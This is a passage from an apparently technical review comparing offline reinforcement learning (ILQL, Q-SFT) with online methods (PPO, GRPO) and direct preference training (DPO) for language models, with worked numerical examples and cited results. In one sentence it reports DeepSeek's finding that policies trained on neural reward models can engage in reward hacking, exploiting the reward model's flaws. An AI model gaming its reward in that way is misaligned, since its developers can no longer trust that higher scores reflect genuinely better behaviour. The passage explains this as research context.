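The claim about simulators was mostly a prediction in 2022, and it has held up well even though language models have improved enormously since. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to real customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated customers volunteered complete information and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), including Levine, tested 24 simulators in *Measuring and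 Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. In conversations about coding, even the closest simulator differed from real users almost nine times as much as one group of real users differed from another.

Such gaps affect training too. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant online against different simulators and then had 283 people use the resulting assistants. Training against a model that merely played the role of a user had almost no benefit, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. Training against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised that figure to 58.1%.

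The premise was right, but offline training no longer follows directly from it, because old logs can also train a simulator for an online method to practice against. Suh and colleagues also tried a method with no simulator, in which the assistant writes one new reply to a real conversation and a judge model scores it. This method matched the best simulator-trained assistant on a benchmark of real requests but did worse in full simulated conversations. Neither method learns values from fixed data, and the study did not test one that does. Offline training also doesn't remove the need for simulators during evaluation. Snell and colleagues used one to answer ILQL's questions in their picture-guessing dialogue task.

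The cost argument has since been extended to tasks that involve no people. In *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that most current methods update the model once on each batch of generated text and then discard it, which is wasteful when one attempt at a long task is expensive. They propose using Bellman updates to learn from old batches again. Their argument supports learning values from old data, but not training only on a fixed dataset.

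### Combining parts of different examples

Repeated Bellman updates are harder to run than the other ways of using the same data, so the case for ILQL depends heavily on what they add. Snell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with film reviews, where the reward is how positive the review is. Reviews that begin "The movie was" tend to be favorable. Those that begin "The movie wasn't" tend to be unfavorable, yet the most enthusiastic reviews of all also begin that way. Here is a version with invented numbers, for 100 reviews:

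```
The movie
├── was good                       50 reviews   reward 6
└── wasn't
    ├── good                       40 reviews   reward 1
    └── just
        ├── bad, it was awful       8 reviews   reward 0
        └── good, it was superb     2 reviews   reward 10
```

A one-step value method estimates the average score that has followed each word. That average is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ for "just" and $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ for "wasn't". It is 6 for "was", so the method starts with "was" and never scores more than 6. Its estimates favor "good" after "wasn't just", but it never generates "wasn't just".

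A Bellman backup replaces the average with the value of the best next word, according to the previous round's estimates. With $\gamma = 1$:

| Estimates | "was" | "wasn't" | "just" after "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over the data | 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| After one round of backups | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| After two rounds | 6 | 10 | 10 |

After one round the high reward has reached "just" but not "wasn't", and the opening is still wrong. The second round corrects it.

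ILQL uses an expectile where this table uses a maximum, so it loses some of the reward at every choice. At $\tau = 0.9$, the value of "just" settles at 6.9 and that of "wasn't" at 5.1, and ILQL would still prefer "was". The preference flips at about $\tau = 0.93$, above the 0.6 to 0.9 range that Snell and colleagues used in training. The benefit of repeated updates therefore depends on how rare the good continuations are and how many choices separate them from the start.

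The example also has a weakness, because the data already contains the best review in full. Filtered fine-tuning on the top 2% would reproduce it. (Fine-tuning on the top 10% would average 6.8, because eight of the ten remaining reviews say "was good".) If the values are stored in a table, the best single response they can produce is always already in the data. The state is the entire text so far, so a path that uses only continuations from the data is itself a text from the data. Combining parts of different texts requires either another speaker, whose different replies can call for different writers' tactics, or a network that treats different texts as the same situation.

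Levine's own example relies on the network. One support worker cheers customers up but rarely fixes anything, while another is good with technical problems but poor with people. To put numbers on it, suppose the friendly worker gets 80% of customers into a good mood and solves 10% of cases regardless. The technical worker gets only 20% into a good mood, solves half of those cases and 10% of the others, and so solves 18% overall. A friendly opening followed by technical troubleshooting would solve

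$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 42\%,$$

even if no conversation in the log combines the two.

To discover this, the value network has to recognize a good mood as the same state in both workers' conversations, even though the conversations may have no sentences in common. Levine expects pretrained models to have such concepts already, but says it was unclear how much this would reduce the data needed. Applications up to then had used tens of thousands of interactions.

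In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) gave the argument some theoretical support. They found that offline RL can significantly outperform imitation when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy. On long tasks, offline RL trained on sufficiently noisy data could even outperform imitation trained on expert data. Their experiments covered robots, mazes and Atari games. For text, Snell and colleagues used the word game Wordle and the picture-guessing dialogues.

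### Learning what to avoid

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model on only the best examples. Snell and colleagues object that the model could have learned what not to write from the rejected ones.

Noisy labels make the loss worse. Suppose a forum's data contains 60 sarcastic replies and 40 plain ones, and moderators flag half of the sarcastic replies as toxic. Flagged replies get a reward of $-10$, and the 70 that pass get 0. A model that imitates those 70, of which 30 are sarcastic, will be sarcastic 43% of the time, and moderators would flag about 21% of its output. A value network trained on all 100 replies learns that sarcasm has an average reward of $-5$. Steering with $\beta = 1$ then cuts sarcasm from 60% of replies to 1%.

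The token values also show which words lower the expected reward. In a toxic Reddit comment that a filtered model had produced, the word "censor" had an advantage of $-0.9$.

This is a convincing argument against filtering, but a much weaker one for choosing ILQL over other methods that use bad examples. A one-step value method averages over the same labels, PPO makes tokens with negative advantages less likely, and DPO trains on the rejected response as well as the chosen one.

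Bad examples also can't supply good replies that a dataset lacks, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge that ILQL may not work when the data is highly suboptimal. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), from Levine's group, addresses this by using a language model to rewrite the weak parts of finished conversations, based on how the other person reacted. Offline RL then trains agents on the original data plus the rewrites. In a study with real users, these agents did much better than earlier ones at mental health support and at soliciting charitable donations.

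### Preferences in a separate network

Because ILQL keeps its values separate from the behavior model, a user can still trade variety for reward after training by raising $\beta$, the weight on those values. In a study by Snell and colleagues, people judged sets of comments generated at $\beta = 4$ more diverse than sets generated at $\beta = 32$ in 282 of 289 comparisons. A user can also pair one behavior model with several value networks, each with its own reward.

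*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) takes the separation further. Companies often sell access to their largest models without letting customers train them this way, so the method leaves the language model unchanged and uses IQL's losses to train a small network with two hidden layers. This network takes a summary of the conversation and a proposed strategy, and predicts how likely various outcomes are. The language model uses these predictions to revise the strategy. The training data can come from any earlier agent, including one that tried incorrect strategies. ILQL couldn't steer a model that returns only text, because its sampling rule needs the model's probability for every token.

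An obvious objection is that the underlying model never learns the preferences. Without the value network, only the behavior model remains, and it imitates the dataset, including the toxic comments. Anyone who drops the value network to save compute, or copies only the behavior model's weights, gets a model with no preference training. PPO and DPO, by contrast, change the policy's own weights, so any copy of the policy keeps the preferences. The difference may matter little to a company that runs both networks on its own servers. But if the company publishes the weights, good behavior depends on every user choosing to run the value network.

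Training an actor, as IQL does, would put the preferences into the model but give up the adjustable $\beta$. Snell and colleagues left this step out partly because they had found it somewhat unstable on language models.

Levine's group has since become more critical of ILQL's design. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, concede that offline RL does not reliably beat supervised fine-tuning in dialogue. They still hold that long conversations call for value functions, and suspect that the trouble lies partly in the value heads, which start from random weights and make no use of the probabilities that the model learned in pretraining. Their alternative trains a model's token probabilities to serve as values, using a weighted form of the usual cross-entropy loss. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and leaving aside sampling error, the learned probability $p$ satisfies

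$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^{\star}(s,a) \;\le\; p(a \mid s) \;\le\; Q^{\star}(s,a),$$

so it never overstates a token's value. At generation, *Q-SFT* still combines these probabilities with a separate behavior model, so the objection about detachable preferences applies to it as well.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) also favors real logs over a simplistic simulator, but it rejects learned values. It argues that Q-learning is too unstable for dialogue and instead uses supervised learning on objectives computed in hindsight. Part of its objection concerns Q-values for actions outside the data, a problem that affects ILQL only during generation.

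Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argue that a single number is a poor way to judge language because it hides why a reply might fail and gives little guidance on improving it. They keep the Bellman backup but carry it out in words. A critic, the model that judges actions, learns to describe what will probably happen after an action, using the next step from the data and its own description of what follows. It writes a critique based on several such descriptions, the language model revises its action accordingly, and the policy is trained on the revision. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original IQL, with numerical values for whole utterances and a fixed dataset, but it also trains the policy itself, by imitation weighted toward the actions the critic rates highly.

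## The case for online policy optimization

ILQL and related methods learn from text that other writers produced. Supporters of online training object that this text contains other writers' mistakes instead of the model's own, and that it becomes less relevant as the model improves. They want the model to write new responses throughout training and learn from the scores those responses receive, as PPO does.

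### Coverage

Small errors can lead a model away from its training data. If it picks an odd token 1% of the time, about 63% of its 100-token responses contain at least one, and everything after that token continues a text unlike those it trained on. Srivastava and Aggarwal call this problem by its standard name, exposure bias. In supervised training, the model predicts each token from text in the dataset, but in use it predicts from its own output. Online training scores responses that contain the model's own errors, so the model can learn to avoid or recover from them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classifies training methods first by where their text comes from and then by the form of their loss, because the source of the text determines which situations and failures the model encounters in training.

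Preference pairs leave another gap, because they rank only the responses they contain. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and the dataset's only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO raises the probability of the first response relative to the second, so it can reach its lowest possible loss with a policy that never writes the second, writes the first 10% of the time and writes the third 90% of the time, although the data contain no information about the third. PPO's objective rules this policy out, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never writes.

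Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, developed this argument into a theorem. It depends on how much likelier a response can become under a trained policy than under the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Global coverage means that one constant $C$ works for every policy, so the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires the constant to work only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The theorem is that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

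The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward, and that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Both methods must learn the reward with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ over such responses. For RLHF, the reward model's scores must also stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, and the optimizer must find the best policy for that reward model. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then at most $2R'/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, and the policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, using the local $C$. DPO has the same guarantee with the global $C$. It has no guarantee without global coverage, because some policy meets the accuracy condition and still scores minus infinity on the objective.

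That infinity comes from the KL penalty, so the policy's text need not be terrible. The proof also shows only that a bad solution exists, not that training finds it. A real language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. $C$ would have to be at least that large, which makes DPO's guarantee useless. The local constant may also grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, so RLHF's guarantee is useful only where that constant is modest.

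In this theorem, fresh text helps by keeping the policy close to the reference model, and this requires no scores. Song and colleagues tested the idea with a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own unscored responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still trailed the published results for PPO.

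### Fresh text with the same loss

It isn't obvious that fresh text should help any further in RLHF. The reward model that scores it learned from the same comparisons that DPO trains on, so fresh text adds no new human judgment. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether it helps by comparing offline and online versions of the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. The offline version trained on fixed pairs, while the online version trained on pairs that the current policy wrote and a preference model labeled.

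The experiments used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model replaced human judges, relabeling the datasets and evaluating the final policies. The online version used the golden labels only indirectly, through a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and training length for the offline version, but only one for the online version.

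Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two tasks.

Tang and colleagues then tried to explain the gap. They saved the roughly 128,000 pairs that an online run had generated and trained the offline version on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs improved little on ordinary offline training, except on general chat. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, so the text needs to be recent but doesn't have to be brand new.

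Broader data barely helped, which shows that a realistic increase in coverage may not be enough for an IPO-like method. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, because 128,000 pairs are nowhere near global coverage.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When the fully trained online policy generated both responses in every pair, offline training on those pairs produced a model only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the online policy. Offline training did well only when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

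The offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs of responses correctly 60–70% of the time, while the online policies did so about 50% of the time or less. The online policies still wrote better responses, so the gap did not come from offline policies being worse at telling good responses from bad. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

The result depended partly on the loss. With a simpler loss that only imitates the better response in each pair, a gap remained on most tasks, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explained most of the difference for this supervised loss.

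### PPO, DPO and semi-online training

Xu and colleagues compared complete methods, so their results don't isolate the effect of where the training text came from. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons with offline DPO and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. An iterative version of DPO, trained on its own new responses with labels from a reward model, lost to PPO by 36% to 28%.

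The gap was much larger on a safety dataset whose responses differed from those the starting model had learned to write. PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on new responses raised it to 99.9%, but the answers remained less helpful than PPO's.

On competitive programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model and test cases as the reward, the methods diverged further:

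| Method | Problems solved in CodeContests |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

The model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. DPO's score of zero suggests a broken training run more than a limit of offline learning, and the DPO model produced many meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO stayed far below the model it started from, even though it trained on fresh text. PPO also needed careful setup. On another programming benchmark, a baseline version of PPO solved 18% of introductory problems, against 38.6% for supervised fine-tuning. Normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

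Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, got much better results from online DPO than from offline DPO. They varied how often the model that writes the training responses receives the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model writes every response. In online training, the model writing the responses receives new weights after every update, and in semi-online training, every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics with an automatic answer checker, and separately on requests from real ChatGPT users with a reward model.

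| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

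In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On ordinary requests, however, refreshing every ten updates achieved nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4) but only about 40% of it on ArenaHard (judged by GPT-4o), and Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable.

Semi-online training is easier to organize, because many machines can write the responses for the next 100 updates in parallel. In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, however, the variety of the model's next-token choices collapsed during training.

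### Repeated training on fixed data

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, tested a different kind of offline method. Their dataset held 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems, each labeled by whether it passed. A correct program earned a reward of 1, and a failed one earned between $-0.1$ and $-1$, depending on the type of failure. The researchers computed each program's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other programs in its group from its own reward. They then raised the probability of programs with positive advantages and lowered that of the rest. This is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy-gradient method that learns no value function and usually runs online, applied here to fixed text.

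They trained six models for ten passes over the data, each on a single GPU, and measured the percentage of simple Python problems in the MBPP benchmark that each solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Before | Best | Best pass | After ten passes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 | 35 min |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 2 h 32 min |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 | 2 h 45 min |
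| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 | 2 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 | 5 h 32 min |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 h 23 min |

The gains are large for a few hours of work, though choosing the best pass by its benchmark score inflates them. Some of the improvement may also be in the format of the answers, since one failed answer from the smallest model repeated the question and then trailed off into unrelated words. The study had no online run for comparison, so it shows that offline training can help but not how offline and online training compare.

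Training on a fixed dataset plausibly explains the collapse in the last passes. Once a bad program becomes unlikely, an online learner rarely generates it again, so it stops lowering its probability. In a fixed dataset, the program returns in every pass, and the model can always reduce the loss by making it even less likely. Anand and colleagues found that the model's preferred tokens drifted away from those in the dataset, usually faster for incorrect programs than for correct ones. The variance of the log-probabilities exceeded 3,000 in some collapsed runs, compared with less than 0.12 in stable ones. They recommend stopping early and replacing some of the samples. Online training can also collapse, but they attribute that mainly to variance in the advantages.

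### What carries over to ILQL

These experiments tested several offline methods, but none of them learned Q-values:

| Study | Offline method | Online comparison | Source of offline text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | DPO | HyPO, with unscored new text | public preference data |
| Tang and colleagues | IPO; imitation of the better response | same losses | public preference data |
| Xu and colleagues | DPO | PPO, iterative DPO | public preference data and code |
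| Lanchantin and colleagues | DPO | DPO, GRPO | the starting model |
| Anand and colleagues | RLOO | none | human programmers |

The size of DPO's deficit therefore does not predict ILQL's, and two of the failures should not affect ILQL. In the three-response example, ILQL could not move 90% of the probability to the third response, because its steering only multiplies the behavior model's probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero. If the Q-values in a context span a range of $W$, steering can make a token at most $e^{\beta W}$ times likelier. This bound makes ILQL more like RLHF with a bounded reward than like DPO. The bound loosens over a long response because the factors multiply from token to token. The coverage theorem also doesn't address errors in values learned by bootstrapping.

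The collapse on code shouldn't carry over to ILQL either. ILQL fits its values with squared errors, which have a finite minimum, and trains its behavior model only to imitate the data. Anand and colleagues cite instability in ILQL as a reason to avoid Q-learning, but Snell and colleagues had found the instability in training an actor, which ILQL doesn't do.

ILQL gets no feedback on its own output, so nothing corrects its value estimates for tokens that are absent from the data. Bootstrapping probably makes this worse. However, Tang and colleagues found a clear gap between online and offline training even with IPO, which does no bootstrapping and so should have been easier to train offline than ordinary reinforcement learning. The closest test of Q-learning is the robot experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, in which a passive copy of an algorithm did worse than the original on the same data,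 but that algorithm lacked ILQL's safeguards.

The imitation result is more encouraging for ILQL. Shuffled data with good coverage was enough for the imitation loss, and ILQL's losses are also supervised in form. More varied data might therefore help ILQL more than it helped IPO, but this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with Q-values.

### The offline reply

Defenders of offline training mostly accept that old text has limits, but they dispute how new the text must be. *REGEN* (2026) lists three drawbacks of strict online training: generating responses, scoring them and updating the model must happen in sequence, the machines for each step must stay synchronized, and most of the budget is spent on responses of fairly low value.

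*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) argues for having the model answer every question once, storing the answers and training on them. Separating generation from training avoids one source of instability and lets researchers try many losses and learning rates on one dataset. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that reuses earlier samples matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code while needing fewer samples. The paper names training value functions on such data as a next step.

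These methods are only loosely offline, because the training text came from the model being trained or an earlier version of it. ILQL could also be trained this way, since its losses can be computed on text from any source. A developer could generate new responses with the steered model, score them, add them to the dataset and update the values. The semi-online results suggest that refreshing the data occasionally might provide much of the benefit of online training.

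Online training can also lose coverage that a dataset would have kept. Suppose a model writes a response worth 1 with 20% probability, one worth 0.95 with 70%, and one worth 0 with 10%. One exact gradient step on the average reward, with a learning rate of 1, raises the average from 0.865 to 0.876. But the probability of the best response falls from 20% to 19.8%, because the second-best is so common that its probability grows faster.

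Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can go much further with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. They construct a case in which the starting model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet the probability of that response shrinks almost to zero while the average reward rises. The model then writes it so rarely that it learns almost nothing from it, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit real improvement is also too weak to stop the decline.

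They propose repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy, which allows a strong penalty at every stage. This fits with the gain Xu and colleagues saw when the reference model followed the policy. The theorem concerns a constructed case, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real models. But training can't remove the best response from a fixed dataset that contains it.

The offline case is strongest where nobody can score new text reliably. A program can quickly check a mathematical answer, but it can't check whether a reply would have kept a real customer, because that depends on the customer. A reward model trained on old conversations could estimate this, but it would also be extrapolating. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Online training on a frozen reward model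 therefore corrects only the errors to which that model gives low scores.

### What developers use

By 2024 PPO had the most prominent record: Xu and colleagues credit it with ChatGPT and Claude. Since then GRPO has become the most common choice, according to Anand and colleagues. With $N$ responses to a prompt, GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j,$$

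usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones get $+0.75$ and the rest $-0.25$ before that division. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

This works well with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the answer rather than from a learned model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the combination famous with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the R1 report on its first stage, R1-Zero, which rewarded only correct answers and the right format. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model there because it had found that such models "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, where the policy learns to exploit their flaws.

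DeepSeek (2026) describes a more elaborate process for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. Rules and test cases score the tasks that a program can check. For the other tasks, the model being trained also scores the answers using written scoring guides, replacing the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning improves the model's scoring along with its answers.

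In a final stage, DeepSeek merges more than ten specialist models into one. It used to do this with another round of reinforcement learning, but now uses on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This stage no longer uses a reward, but the model still trains on its own responses.

Huang and colleagues find little agreement among developers of the leading open models on which objective to optimize. They report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, trains its Kimi models with a squared-error loss that fits changes in a response's log-probability to its reward. Even online methods are seldom strictly online. Anand and colleagues point out that developers usually generate text with fast software that only approximates the model in training, so the samples do not come from exactly the policy being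 updated.

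## The case for direct preference training without a value network

Supporters of direct preference training accept ILQL's premise that a fixed dataset can be enough, but see no need for Q-heads, expectiles or Bellman updates. RLHF's objective has an exact solution, and a single supervised loss can fit a language model to it. DPO is the best-known method of this kind.

### Deriving DPO

For each prompt, RLHF seeks the highest average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

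*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the known result that the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x),$$

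and substituting this into the objective turns it into $\lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star})$. The policy affects only the KL term, which is smallest when $\pi = \pi^{\star}$.

In the shoe example, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the solution is:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes gladly | 1 | 10% | 78.4% |
| Yes whatever | 0 | 40% | 2.1% |
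| No sorry | 0.4 | 50% | 19.5% |

For a real prompt nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the formula for the reward into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

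The policy now doubles as the reward model, and $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is its implicit reward.

DPO training is ordinary supervised learning on stored preference pairs. It needs the reference model's probabilities, but these never change. *Agent Q* (2024), which applies DPO to agents that act over many steps, stores them with the data and so needs no separate reference model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue, though a later comparison by Xu and colleagues favored PPO.

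### One preference pair

Suppose a judge prefers "Yes gladly" to "No sorry". Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The table follows the pair through training, again with $\lambda = 0.2$:

| Policy | Yes gladly | No sorry | Reward margin | Loss | Update weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partly trained | 20% | 40% | 0.183 | 0.606 | 0.45 |
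| Best policy | 78.4% | 19.5% | 0.600 | 0.437 | 0.35 |

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update weight is $\sigma$ of the negative margin, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

A margin of 0.6 is correct if judges pick "Yes gladly" 65% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for rewards of 1 and 0.4. If the dataset contains this pair only once, the margin can grow past 0.6, because widening it always lowers the loss.

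Both responses can also lose probability to others, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example. If "Yes gladly" fell to 5% and "No sorry" to 10%, the loss would be the same 0.606 as in the second row. Chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is expected when the reference model was first fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Averaged over text from the reference model, the implicit reward starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from that model.

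### A language model as a Q-function

DPO treats a whole response as one action, so it seems to skip what ILQL was built to learn, namely which tokens lead to reward. The main result of *From r to Q* is that a DPO-trained model contains such token values anyway. Its derivation uses "soft" values, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

$$Q^{\star}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t) + V^{\star}(s_{t+1})$$

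$$V^{\star}(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q^{\star}(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad \pi^{\star}(a\mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q^{\star}(s,a)-V^{\star}(s))/\lambda\big)$$

The last formula is a softmax, which language models also use to turn their raw output scores, or logits, into probabilities. The logits, multiplied by $\lambda$, can therefore serve as $Q^{\star}$. The logits of any language model, even an untrained one, are optimal soft Q-values for some reward, so DPO's contribution is to find a reward that fits the preferences.

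Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting the first equation gives, for each token,

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^{\star}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\star}(s_t).$$

The right side is an advantage. Summing it over a response leaves the total reward minus $V^{\star}(s_0)$, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Two responses to the same prompt share $V^{\star}(s_0)$, so it cancels when they are compared, and the result is exactly the DPO loss.

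For the best policy in the shoe example, the implicit rewards of the tokens are:

| Token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.10 |
| "No" | −0.19 |
| "gladly" after "Yes" | 0.32 |
| "whatever" after "Yes" | −0.68 |
| "sorry" after "No" | 0 |

Without any Bellman updates, the model has learned that "Yes" is the better opening, even though "Yes" did worse on average in the data. The soft value after "Yes" is 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 from IQL's expectile at $\tau = 0.9$. Like $\tau$, $\lambda$ sets where the value falls between the data's average and its maximum, with a smaller $\lambda$ moving it toward the maximum.

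The result assumes that each token fully determines the next state, as it does within a single response. It also assumes that the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. Finally, the data must cover enough responses to determine the policy. If it only compared "Yes gladly" with "No sorry", a model could reach the same margin of 0.6 without learning anything about the opening. It could open with "No" half the time, always follow "Yes" with "gladly", and follow "No" with "sorry" only a quarter of the time.

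The evidence from real models is weaker than the theory. Rafailov and colleagues put a false salary and job level into a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, and the implicit rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model identified the errors. This is one example, not a measurement. They also tried beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15%, comparable to published gains from search with a separate value function. With more beams, the answers became extremely long and the win rate fell, so implicit values also fail when optimized too hard.

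DPO has a counterpart even to ILQL's adjustable steering. Rafailov and colleagues show that multiplying a base model's token probabilities by $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$, where $\pi$ is a DPO-trained model, is equivalent to steering with an advantage. A separate value network is therefore most useful where the assumptions fail. Rafailov and colleagues say that which approach performs better is still largely an open question.

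### Training toward a better policy's token probabilities

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse-Q*, connect the two families by working in the opposite direction. They first estimate a better policy and then use its token probabilities as training targets. The estimate contrasts two versions of a model, such as one prompted with principles of good behavior, $\pi_w$, and one without them, $\pi_l$:

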